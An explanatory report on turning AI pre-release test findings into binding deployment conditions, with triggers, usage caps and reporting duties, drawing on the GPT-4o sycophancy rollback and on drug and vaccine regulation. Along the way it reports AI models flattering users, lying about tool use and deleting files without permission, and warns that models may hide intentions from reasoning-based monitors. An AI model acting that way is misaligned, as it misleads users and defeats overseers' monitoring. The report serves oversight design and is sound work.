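# Turning pre-deployment test findings into enforceable conditions on deployed AI models

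## What a deployment condition is

Companies that build large AI models test them before release. Some tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. Others measure how it tends to behave, such as how often it flatters the user or makes up facts. The developer usually publishes the results in a system card, a document released alongside the model, but publishing a result does not oblige anyone to act on it. A deployment condition is a requirement on a released model that specifies what is measured, the limit, the action that follows a breach, and who checks.

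### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

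OpenAI had run its usual checks. The new version scored well on fixed sets of test prompts. It also did well in an A/B test, in which the company gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old version. But some of the in-house experts who talk to each candidate model before launch reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The launch process included no test for sycophancy, so nobody could quantify their complaint. OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later described this as the wrong call.

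Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found the candidate model too eager to validate users. Three employees told the reporters that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts may be compatible, since a chat channel is not a formal flag, but in both of them somebody inside the company had noticed a problem before launch.

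The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's words. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat behavioural problems, such as hallucination, deception and problems with personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good.

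OpenAI had a finding before launch but did not act on it, because no rule required it to. The promise it made afterwards addresses the decision to launch, but does not specify what level of sycophancy in a model already in use would oblige OpenAI to act, how fast it would have to act, or who would notice if it didn't.

### The six parts of a condition

A condition that could have bound OpenAI that week would have needed to specify six things: the quantity measured, how it is measured, the limit and the period it covers, the required action and its deadline, who checks, and the sanction. The table compares a vague promise, "we will monitor for misuse", with a complete condition on sycophancy. The figures in the last column are invented for illustration.

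| Part | "We will monitor for misuse" | A complete condition |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | "Misuse", undefined | Share of ChatGPT responses that are sycophantic under a written definition |
| Measuring procedure | Missing | A fixed grader labels a random sample of 5,000 responses a day |
| Limit and period | Missing | At most 1.5 times the previous model's rate over any two days |
| Action and deadline | Missing | Restore the previous model within 24 hours |
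| Checker | The company, by implication | An outside auditor relabels part of the sample |
| Sanction | Missing | A fine for each day of delay |

A company could keep the vague promise by having one employee skim some logs every month, and no amount of misuse would break it.

Much of the difficulty is in measurement. A grader is a model or person that labels whether outputs show a given behaviour, and graders make mistakes. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced a weak score on hateful content to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports error rates for a grader that checks for deception by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. On an internal validation set, about 81% of the grader's flags were correct, and it caught about 84% of the deceptive cases. A 2% limit on "deception" would in practice be a limit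 on what this grader flags, and a different grader could produce a different rate for the same model. This is the case for a frozen measurement procedure, a sampling and grading method that the parties fix before release and rerun unchanged afterwards.

A test's error rate depends on the sample as much as on the grader. When OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health in October 2025, it built them from cases that its existing models handled badly, and warned that the error rates did not represent average traffic. Such a test is good for finding faults, but its score cannot serve directly as a limit on a live service. OpenAI came closer to a usable measure in the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card, where it estimated how often the model would break content policies in production. It cautioned that traffic changes over time and that the estimates cover only the model, without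 the other safety layers around it. Whoever drafts a condition therefore has to decide whether it applies to the model alone or to the whole product.

Older industries offer a pattern for setting the limit and period. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a US aviation rule that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. That limit is absolute, whereas AI developers more often compare a new model with a baseline, such as their own last model or a competitor's. The paper warns that if the baseline shifts, the absolute level of risk can rise gradually without anyone noticing.

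The GPT-4o case shows how this could happen. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic; chief executive Sam Altman had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. The condition in the table would therefore have compared the April model with a sycophantic baseline and, on a breach, returned users to it. An absolute limit would have avoided this, but someone would have had to decide how much sycophancy is acceptable.

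Common forms of condition include trigger thresholds, usage caps and reporting duties. A trigger threshold is a measured level at which a stated action becomes due, like the 1.5-times limit in the table. Choosing a level that chance variation won't trip is a separate statistical problem. A usage cap limits who may use a model, for what, or how much. In 2021, OpenAI barred outside developers from using its models for adult content. Its plan for a more restrictive model for teenagers, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe, is a cap by age. Caps need checking too, for example by finding out how many teenagers get past the age check. A reporting duty requires telling a named body about a defined event within a set time. It can accompany a trigger threshold or stand on its own, and the recipient of the report decides what to do next.

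### Capability findings and propensity findings

Which form fits depends largely on what the test found. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability roughly as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a behavioural tendency. For example, a model may be able to teach someone to make a bioweapon and still not do so. A capability finding is a test result about what a model can do when pushed, and a propensity finding is one about how often it does something without being pushed.

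The GPT-5 system card contains both. On the capability side, OpenAI tested for help with biological weapons, using methods that included retraining the model into a "helpful-only" version. Every model shown scored above the median expert's 22.1% on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, but below the median expert's 42% on 108 questions about flawed laboratory protocols. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the reasoning version of GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, which is its threshold for "High" capability in that field. It still treated the model as High as a precaution, and switched on the safeguards for that level.

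Monitoring a rate would work poorly for this kind of danger. If one user in fifty million gets real help with a pathogen, the rate in ordinary traffic is close to zero, and the harm may have happened by the time anyone counts it. Precautions have to be in place beforehand, so capability findings usually lead to safeguards, restricted access or a delayed release. Ziosi and colleagues explain that developers' safety frameworks (their published policies for severe risks) usually specify mitigations that apply once a model crosses a capability threshold. They also point out that capability is only a proxy for risk. The amount of harm also depends on who has access to the model and what other obstacles they face.

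Sycophancy and deception, by contrast, occur across many ordinary conversations, most instances do limited damage, and a developer can count them. OpenAI scored GPT-4o at 0.145 for sycophancy on a fixed set of prompts and GPT-5's main model at 0.052 (lower is better). In early live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less among paid users. In conversations representative of real use, the grader described above flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from an older model, o3, and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version. A developer can track rates like these after release and set a trigger threshold for them, though the card gives no such threshold for its sycophancy results.

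*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) accepts that aggregate rates are informative for monitoring but lists several faults. A single score depends on the mix of situations in the test, and many tests ask a model what it would do instead of observing what it does. The paper adds that more capability generally means more success at a task, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can do harm, so its mathematical model gives each task an ideal range with a lower and an upper bound. Some ChatGPT users complained that GPT-5, which was less validating, had become cold. A limit on how warmly a model treats people might need a minimum as well as a maximum.

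Until April 2025, OpenAI also treated the two kinds of finding differently when deciding whether to launch a model. By OpenAI's account, the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception served more to track progress. A propensity finding, even a well-measured one, therefore had little formal power to stop a release.

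### Data available after release

Enforcing a condition on a released model requires data from that model. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the available information into three categories: model integration and usage, application usage, and impacts and incidents.

Integration and usage data show where a model is used and how much, in total or by industry or region. The model's host, the company whose servers run it, usually holds these data. Application usage data show what people do with a particular product, and come from logs and user feedback that the application's developer holds. Incident reports record harms and near misses. They often reach the public through voluntary databases, which Ziosi and colleagues note lean towards events that attracted attention, not necessarily the most frequent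 or severe ones.

Logs are the essential source for most propensity limits, and also the hardest to share. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends records complete enough to trace the inputs, outputs and system states that led to an incident, but acknowledges that keeping such detailed records increases the risk to privacy. Commercial secrecy is another obstacle, because competitors can see from usage by sector where the customers are. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have no central host that could supply logs.

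A company can also hold the logs without checking them for a particular harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company was tracking how often users came back, and the sycophantic update looked like a success by that measure.

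The fullest survey of monitoring is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It concludes that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology are still "nascent".

Participants in workshops held in April and May 2025 raised complaints about every part of a condition. They found it "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The correct labels needed to check a grader arrive late, are expensive or do not exist. Participants wanted "deviation thresholds" to trigger a review or a correction, and did not know what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly. They asked who should do the monitoring, observed that outside evaluations are often one-off events, and saw few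 incentives to report incidents. These anonymous remarks are better evidence of what practitioners find hard than of how common each gap is. OpenAI's later production estimates partly address the quantity and the procedure, but not who checks or the consequences of a breach.

People who want binding conditions disagree about who should write them. Some would have a regulator license models and attach conditions to the licence, as drug regulators do with certain medicines. Others rely on companies' own commitments, or on staged release, in which a developer widens access as evidence comes in. Disclosure laws require less. Developers must publish their policies and report incidents, but the limits are mostly left to them. Much of the disagreement is about three questions. The first is how well tests before release predict behaviour in use. Fixing limits in advance makes sense if they predict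 it well, but a small and closely watched release looks safer if they don't. The second is whether outsiders can verify claims about a model running on a company's own servers. If they can't, a licence may rest on the same trust as a voluntary promise. The third is whether regulators will act when companies miss their deadlines. If they don't, carefully drafted conditions will achieve little.

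## From a measured rate to a trigger, a cap and a reporting duty

Writing a deployment condition means turning a test result into numbers that somebody can check. Suppose, using invented figures, that pre-release tests predict a model will mislead users about its tool use in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, for instance by making up the result of a web search it never ran. After release, the developer runs a grader over a random sample of 200,000 conversations each week and must act if the grader flags 40 or more.

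The behaviour is real, and OpenAI calls it "Lying About Tools". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 65 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and about 207 for GPT-5.4. The paper also describes how to get the forecast through a deployment simulation, in which the new model answers conversations that users had with an earlier model and a grader counts the bad answers.

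### Choosing the trigger level

Suppose for now that the grader makes no mistakes. If the forecast is right, it will flag 20 conversations a week on average, but one week may bring 15 and the next 26. When each of many independent conversations has the same small chance of a flag, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of μ, the probability of exactly k flags is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

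With μ = 20, the probabilities of 40, 41, 42 and so on add up to a false alarm chance of about 0.005%, or one week in 19,000. If the true rate is 25 per 100,000, μ is 50, and the same sum gives a 93.5% chance of detecting the problem in the first week. The chance of missing it two weeks running is about 0.4%.

The trigger is much slower to detect a smaller rise. At a true rate of 15 per 100,000, which is 50% above the forecast, it fires in only 4.6% of weeks, so the average wait is about five months. A lower trigger would detect the rise sooner but would also cause more false alarms.

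| Trigger (flags per week) | False alarm in one week | At least one false alarm in 52 weeks | Weekly detection at 25 per 100,000 | Weekly detection at 15 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.2% | 68% | 99.9% | 52% |
| 35 | 0.15% | 7.5% | 98.9% | 20% |
| 40 | 0.005% | 0.3% | 93.5% | 4.6% |

Drafters are likely to overlook the third column. If p is the chance of a false alarm in one week, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^52. With a trigger at 30, the weekly risk is only 2.2%, but a developer with a sound model would more likely than not have to withdraw it at some point in the year.

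These figures also assume a constant underlying rate, but Williams and colleagues found that rates can change from week to week even when the model is unchanged. If the rate rises to 15 one week, the chance of tripping the 40-flag trigger rises from one in 19,000 to about one in 22, which is a reason to leave a wide margin.

### Checking every week

People who monitor vaccines ran into the problem of repeated checks long ago. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, looks for side effects in weekly feeds of electronic health records. Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, describe the test it uses, the maximized sequential probability ratio test. The test works on the running total since monitoring began. If c is the number of events so far and μ the number expected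 by now, the analyst computes

$$LLR = (\mu - c) + c \ln(c/\mu)$$

whenever c is above μ. This log likelihood ratio measures how much better an increased rate explains the data than the expected rate does. The analyst declares a signal as soon as it reaches a critical value. The trick lies in choosing that value before monitoring starts, so that the chance of any false signal over the whole period stays at, say, 5%. According to *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, the calculation needs the number of looks at the data and the sample size expected at each.

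In the illustrative case, 20 expected flags a week over 50 weeks make 1,000, for which Kulldorff and Silva give a critical value of 4.32. The test would signal at 35 flags in the first week, at a total of 131 after five weeks (against 100 expected) or at 244 after ten (against 200). Their value assumes a check after every flag, so checking only weekly would keep the false-alarm risk a little below 5%.

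The test accumulates evidence, so it is good at catching modest, persistent rises. Kulldorff and Silva calculate that if the rate is 1.5 times what was expected, a signal comes after 33 expected events on average, when monitoring is set to stop at 200. That is less than two weeks of traffic in the example. A fixed trigger of 35 flags a week takes about five weeks to catch the same rise, with a similar risk of false alarms over a year.

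The test can signal on the first event if that event comes early enough. One refinement for rarer behaviours is to require at least three or four events before any signal, which Kulldorff and Silva found can both improve the chance of detection and shorten the wait.

A running total, however, eventually picks up differences too small to matter. After 50 weeks the test would signal at 1,095 flags against 1,000 expected, an excess of less than 10%, and few forecasts are that accurate. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) includes a margin in the test to allow for this. Analysts usually test whether the rate is above the baseline, but they can instead test whether it is above 1.5 times the baseline, which would make the limit in the example 15 per 100,000.

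The baseline is uncertain too. If the forecast of 10 came from 20 flags in 200,000 simulated conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 15 per 100,000. Silva and Maro advise using a more cautious version of the test, which allows for this uncertainty, when the comparison data are less than five times the size of the planned monitoring. Here, avoiding that version would take at least 50 million simulated conversations. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million real conversations across four releases, so a realistic AI condition would nearly always need the more cautious version.

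Counts can also change after they are recorded, because doctors revise diagnoses and auditors may overturn a grader's flags. Silva and Maro describe a first check that signals only if all four recorded events fall in the period just after vaccination, with a 1.2% risk of a false alarm. If one of the four turns out to fall outside that period, only three events support the signal. A rule that accepted three would have had an 11% risk, more than double the risk allowed for the whole study. They solve this by deciding in advance how many reversals to tolerate and raising the threshold accordingly. If auditors typically overturn up to three flags a week, a trigger of 43 leaves at least 40 after the audit.

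In vaccine work, a signal mostly starts an investigation. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines*, a study of US children, treats the comparison with historical rates as a rapid screen with limited control for other explanations. In a trial run of the Datalink's system, described in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, an old whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its gentler replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had led the system's founders to expect. Recorded seizure rates had been changing over time, most likely because data collection had improved. An AI developer that starts logging tool calls more completely could similarly mistake a change in its records for a change in the model's behavior.

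*Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reviewed 18 vaccine monitoring studies and found that two-thirds reported no rigorous follow-up of the signals they found. A condition on a deployed AI model that calls for "investigation" should therefore set a deadline and name the action that follows if the investigator finds no innocent explanation.

Alarms with formal guarantees still need a trial run. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied alarms with mathematically guaranteed false-alarm rates to real streams of forecasts, where the assumptions behind the guarantees did not hold. One family of detectors fired in 135 of 135 runs, at every threshold tested. The automatic response to the alarms caused most of the damage. The paper recommends publishing how often an alarm fires on clean data. The equivalent for a deployment condition is to replay the trigger over past weeks in which nothing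 went wrong, before attaching a rollback or a fine to it.

### What the grader gets wrong

So far the grader has been perfect. Suppose instead that it catches 90% of the conversations in which the model misleads the user (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.99% of the rest (its specificity). That would be an excellent grader. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the standard formula for what it will report:

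measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 conversations, the grader finds 9 of the 10. It also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other 99,990, which adds about 10 more. The measured rate is therefore 19 per 100,000, nearly double the true rate. Over half the flags are wrong because conversations that should be flagged are so rare.

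The trigger becomes unreliable if the forecast and the weekly count come from different procedures. Suppose people checked the forecast by hand and arrived at 10 a week, but the developer counts raw grader flags after release. The developer should then expect 38 flags a week, and the 40-flag trigger would fire in about 39% of weeks even if the model behaved exactly as forecast.

One remedy is to run the formula backwards:

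true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee and colleagues estimate sensitivity and specificity from a set of examples that people have also labelled, and widen the confidence interval to account for the set's limited size. For rare behaviours, a small error in the estimated specificity can greatly distort the corrected rate. If the grader's specificity is 99.98% but the developer believes it is 99.99%, a true rate of 10 per 100,000 conversations comes out as 21 after correction. To show with 95% confidence that a grader wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 innocent conversations, people would have to check 30,000 innocent conversations and find no wrong flags, which would take a thousand hours at two minutes each.

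Reading every flagged conversation takes far less work, since there are only a few dozen a week. It removes most of the false positives, but it doesn't find the cases the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader used on AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, and put its sensitivity at roughly 20%. At that sensitivity, a reviewer can infer almost nothing from a flag rate near zero about how often the agents fail.

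A developer also cannot safely reuse one model's correction for grader error on another model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Mistral Large to grade biology answers from two models. He scored the grader as its sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, so that 0 means guesswork and 1 means perfection. It scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In the study, applying a shared correction to both models could reverse the comparison, making the better model look worse with apparent confidence.

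For these reasons, the parties to a condition should write the limit in flags from a frozen measurement procedure and promise nothing about the "true" rate. The forecast is then 10 flags per 100,000, the trigger is 40 flags per 200,000, and the same grader counts the flags for both. Its errors affect both counts, so a large rise in flags most likely means a real change in the model or its use. Williams and colleagues freeze the grader's prompt for each behaviour.

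Freezing the prompt alone is not enough. The study used GPT-5 Thinking, at a high reasoning setting, as its grader. The grader labelled only the last response in each conversation, and for behaviours such as lying about tools it could also read the tested model's private reasoning. The sample excluded business customers, conversations with file attachments and users who had opted out of sharing data. A developer could halve its measured rate by changing any one of these choices, without changing the model.

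Freezing makes counts comparable, but it doesn't make an inaccurate grader accurate. A grader with 99.99% specificity would produce 10 flags per 100,000 for a model that never misled anybody. The parties need to check before release that most flags are genuine and, given Fiedler's results, check again on the new model's own conversations.

### Changing the procedure later

Every grader eventually becomes unsuitable. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends recalibrating alert thresholds regularly, for example monthly or quarterly, and after model updates, changes to safety filters or major shifts in use. It also recommends that organisations set tolerances for false positives and false negatives, record how many of each occur, and log and validate every recalibration.

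This is sensible advice for a company running its own alarms, but in a binding condition it opens a loophole. A developer close to its limit could "recalibrate" to avoid breaching it. It could also reset the baseline to each new model's rate, which is the gradual drift that Ziosi and colleagues warn about. To prevent this, the condition should allow the limit to rise to account for a new grader, but not for a worse model. When the grader has to change, the developer runs the old and new versions on the same conversations for a few weeks, and the checker converts the limit from one to the other. If the new grader flags 30% more of the same conversations, the limit rises by 30%.

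OpenAI has had to do something similar with its published test results. Williams and colleagues note that it recomputed GPT-5's scores after its graders changed, because the original scores could no longer be compared with those of later models.

### From a clean test to a usage cap

A trigger works only if cases occur regularly enough to count. Testing may find no cases of more serious failures, and it is then more useful to ask how many uses the evidence supports. Suppose the same model can also manage files, and in 100,000 trials it never deleted one without permission.

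If the chance of failure per trial is p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a serious complication with a new procedure. For the file-deleting model, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000.

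A monthly cap follows directly. With N uses a month, and the failure rate at its upper bound, the expected number of failures is N × 3/n. To keep that at or below a tolerated number F, the cap has to satisfy

$$N \le \frac{F \times n}{3}$$

If the regulator tolerates three failures a month (F = 3) and the model passed 100,000 trials without a failure (n = 100,000), the cap is 100,000 uses a month, the same as the number of trials. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) similarly point out that seeing no drug reactions among n patients is quite compatible with seeing three among the next n. A developer that wants 10 million uses a month on these terms needs either 10 million clean trials or a regulator willing to tolerate 300 failures a month.

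The cap limits the expected number of failures, so the actual number in a given month can still be higher. With an average of three, there is a 35% chance of four or more. If the test had produced one failure, the upper bound would have been about 4.7 in 100,000 and the cap about 63,000.

The calculation assumes a good deal:

- The trials have to resemble real use, and each has to be an independent draw. A hundred thousand variations on ten prompts are closer to ten trials. Users who deliberately look for failures, and share what they find, break the assumption completely.
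- The grader has to catch every failure. If it catches 90%, the bound rises to 3.3 in 100,000 and the cap falls to 90,000. If it catches 20%, like the grader in *Catching One in Five*, the cap is 20,000.
- The developer has to fix the number of trials in advance. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which uses the rule to decide when to stop collecting data on AI agents, notes that the 95% figure becomes approximate if one checks after every conversation. It also restarts the count when the mix of tasks changes.

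A developer can raise the cap by counting deployed uses without a failure as further trials. After a month of 100,000 such uses, n rises to 200,000, and so does the next month's cap. If no failures occur, the cap doubles every month and passes 100 million in the eleventh month. This works only if the developer checks every use for failures. The confidence level is again approximate.

### Defining a report

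A duty to "report serious problems promptly" leaves the developer to decide what is serious and when it knew. For the trigger in the example, the reportable event can be defined exactly as the weekly count reaching 40. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* raises the open question of whether a failure that recurs across many conversations is one incident or many. This definition settles the question by treating each week in which the count reaches 40 as one event.

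A missed weekly count should also be a reportable event. Otherwise, the easiest way to comply would be to switch off the grader.

The clock needs an equally definite start. The European Commission's reporting template has fields for the dates on which an incident started, was detected and ended, but it doesn't formally define them. "End" could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. If the clock starts when a manager confirms the problem, the developer controls when it starts. A better rule would start the clock when the grading program writes its count to the log, and require that count within two days of the week's end. With a 72-hour deadline for the first report, the recipient would hear about a bad conversation at most 12 days after it happened. For comparison, current statutes allow between 24 hours and 15 days for the most serious incidents.

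The recipient should be a named office with the power to act on the report. A first report can be short if it states clearly what the developer does not yet know. In the template from *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, reporters mark key dates and figures as known, estimated or unknown, and a shared number links the first report to later ones. In the example, the first report would contain the model version, the number of conversations graded and flagged, the relevant dates, a few flagged conversations with personal details removed, the suspected cause and the action taken so far.

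A condition should have other triggers besides automatic counts. The same paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring systems, reported 38.3% of incidents. A condition can therefore let user complaints trigger a special grading run.

### The whole condition

Put together, with figures that remain illustrative, the condition might read as follows.

1. Each week the developer draws 200,000 conversations at random and runs the grader that it lodged with the auditor before release. The grader counts conversations in which the model misled the user about its use of tools. Forecast: 20 a week.
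2. The count must stay below 40 in any week. The running total must also stay below the line in the attached schedule, which tests for a rate above 15 per 100,000 over 33 weeks. The line stands at 188 flags after five weeks and 353 after ten.
3. If a weekly count reaches 40, the auditor has 48 hours to look for a fault in the logging or the grader. If it finds none, the developer switches off the model's tools or restores the previous model within another 24 hours. If only the running total crosses its line, the developer has 14 days to submit a plan for correcting the problem, with dates.
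4. The developer allows the model to manage files in at most 100,000 sessions a month. The auditor raises this cap as sessions without an unauthorised deletion accumulate.
5. The developer reports a breach of clause 2, an unauthorised deletion or a missing weekly count to the regulator within 72 hours of the log entry (or of the time the entry was due). A full account follows within 30 days.
6. The auditor reads every flagged conversation and publishes the share it upholds. If that share falls below four in five, or the grader has to change, the auditor compares old and new graders on the same conversations and converts the limits.
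7. The developer pays a fixed fine for each day that it misses a deadline.

The 33 weeks in the second clause come from the same table of critical values. At 15 per 100,000, the developer expects 30 flags a week, or about 1,000 over the 33 weeks. The parties then start a new total, with a new allowance for false alarms.

### Findings that do not fit

A weekly count is of little use for detecting a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. Williams and colleagues point out that such a failure is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million conversations; the chance is about 10%. The weekly sample of 200,000 would contain one about once a year. To bound the rate at one in 10 million by the rule of three, the developer would need 30 million trials without a failure. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards.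 This can help, but not when the danger comes from a new ability that earlier conversations never used.

A count also covers only behaviour that somebody has already defined. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They calculate that this rules out only new kinds that occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations, assuming their search would have caught any kind that appeared at least ten times.

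Some harms never show up in a single conversation. A user may grow dependent on a chatbot over several months through exchanges that each look harmless, and a grader that labels one response at a time will pass them all. Graders that rely on the model's reasoning could also miss deception. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. These graders would then flag fewer responses, and the developer's compliance would appear to improve.

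## Conditional approval by a regulator, for drugs and for AI

A condition like the one drafted above needs somebody with the power to impose it, and to take the product off the market if the developer breaks it. Drug regulators have had that power for decades. They approve some medicines before the evidence is complete, on condition that the company completes it later. Some academics, campaign groups and US senators want a public authority to have similar powers over AI models.

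### How accelerated approval works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, because patients were dying while trials ran. It covers drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions, and Congress later wrote it into statute. The following example uses a new drug for advanced lung cancer, and its figures are invented.

Patients want to live longer, but showing that the drug extends their lives takes a large trial and several years. Tumour shrinkage can be measured within months, so the company uses it as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The company gives the drug to 100 people, and in 40 of them the tumours shrink by at least 30%.

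The FDA then decides whether tumour shrinkage is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, considering how severe and rare the disease is and what other treatments exist. If it is, the agency can approve the drug. The company must still prove by the ordinary standard that the drug shrinks tumours, and only the link between smaller tumours and longer lives may remain uncertain.

A company that receives approval must usually run a confirmatory trial, which measures survival or another direct benefit. The current statute, *Expedited Approval of Drugs For Serious Or Life-Threatening Diseases Or Conditions* in the U.S. Code, lets the FDA set enrolment targets, the trial protocol and a completion date. It also lets the FDA require the company to submit advertisements at least 30 days before using them.

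If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a traditional one. The agency may, but need not, withdraw the drug if the trial fails, if the company neglects the trial, if other evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or ineffective, or if the company promotes it misleadingly.

Many confirmatory trials ran late, and in December 2022 Congress tightened the law. By 2013 the FDA could already require a trial and withdraw approval if the company neglected it, but the company was entitled to an informal hearing first. The reform replaced the hearing with a written explanation, a meeting with the FDA's commissioner or a delegate, a written appeal and public comment. The company can also ask for an advisory committee if none has yet considered the matter. The reform also made neglecting the trial an offence in itself.

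Companies used to report on their trials once a year. The U.S. Code now requires them to report at least every 180 days and requires the FDA to publish the information promptly.

The most useful change for AI is that the FDA can now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. Once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they may not receive it, and the company has little reason to hurry a result that could end its sales. A developer whose model is already earning money has a similar reason to delay measuring it. The equivalent rule for AI would require the grader, the random sampling and the auditor's access to be working before launch. That would cost far less than starting a clinical trial.

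### Powers over drugs already on sale

Until 2007 the FDA had little power to compel new safety studies after an ordinary approval, and it mostly relied on studies that companies had agreed to do. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 allowed it to impose postmarketing requirements, which are studies or trials that a company must carry out after approval. The FDA can impose a requirement to assess a known serious risk, to follow up a signal of a serious risk, or to look for an unexpected serious risk that the data suggest. If the drug is already on sale, the agency needs new safety information before it can impose a requirement.

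The Act also makes the FDA start with the least burdensome method. Before ordering a study, the agency has to find that reports of side effects and its own monitoring of health records won't be enough to answer the question. Before ordering a clinical trial, it has to find that a study won't be enough either. Before adjustment for inflation, a company that continues a violation after written notice faces a fine of $250,000 for the first 30 days. The fine doubles for each further 30 days, up to $1 million per period, and the total reaches the maximum of $10 million in a single proceeding after about a year.

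The same Act gave the FDA power to require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, a programme that can restrict who prescribes, dispenses or receives a drug. One strict example is the programme for natalizumab (Tysabri), a multiple sclerosis drug. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in November 2004, based on one year of results from two-year trials. Its makers suspended sales three months later, after patients developed a rare brain infection that often kills or disables. Researchers then estimated the risk at about one in 1,000 over 18 months of treatment. Many patients still wanted the drug, and in June 2006 the FDA allowed it back on the market under a programme called TOUCH.

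Under TOUCH, only enrolled doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle the drug, and every patient had to enrol too. Patients received an infusion every four weeks, and before each one a nurse asked about new or worsening problems with thinking, eyesight, balance or strength. If the patient reported any, the infusion had to wait until the doctor cleared it. The doctor examined the patient three and six months after the first infusion and every six months after that, and had to reauthorise the treatment every six months. The infusion centres sent their checklists to the manufacturer, which ran the programme under FDA supervision. After the 2007 Act, TOUCH became a formal risk evaluation and mitigation strategy.

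In this report's terms, TOUCH is a usage cap with a renewal date. It also shows that a regulator can restrict a drug's sale without banning it. A developer could similarly restrict a model that is useful to virologists but dangerous if misused, by limiting detailed laboratory help to verified researchers and making them renew their access every six months. This is easier than with a drug in one respect, because the company hosting a model handles every request, while a drug maker never sees most of its patients. But an AI company can't easily tell whether a verified researcher has lent someone a password, whereas the nurse giving a drug can see the patient.

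### Yearly renewal in the EU

The European Union introduced conditional marketing authorisation in 2006. It covers medicines that address an unmet medical need, mainly for life-threatening or seriously debilitating diseases, rare diseases and emergencies. The European Medicines Agency has to conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks on the data so far, that the company will probably be able to supply the missing data, and that the benefit of having the medicine now outweighs the risk of not yet having that data. The European Commission makes the final decision.

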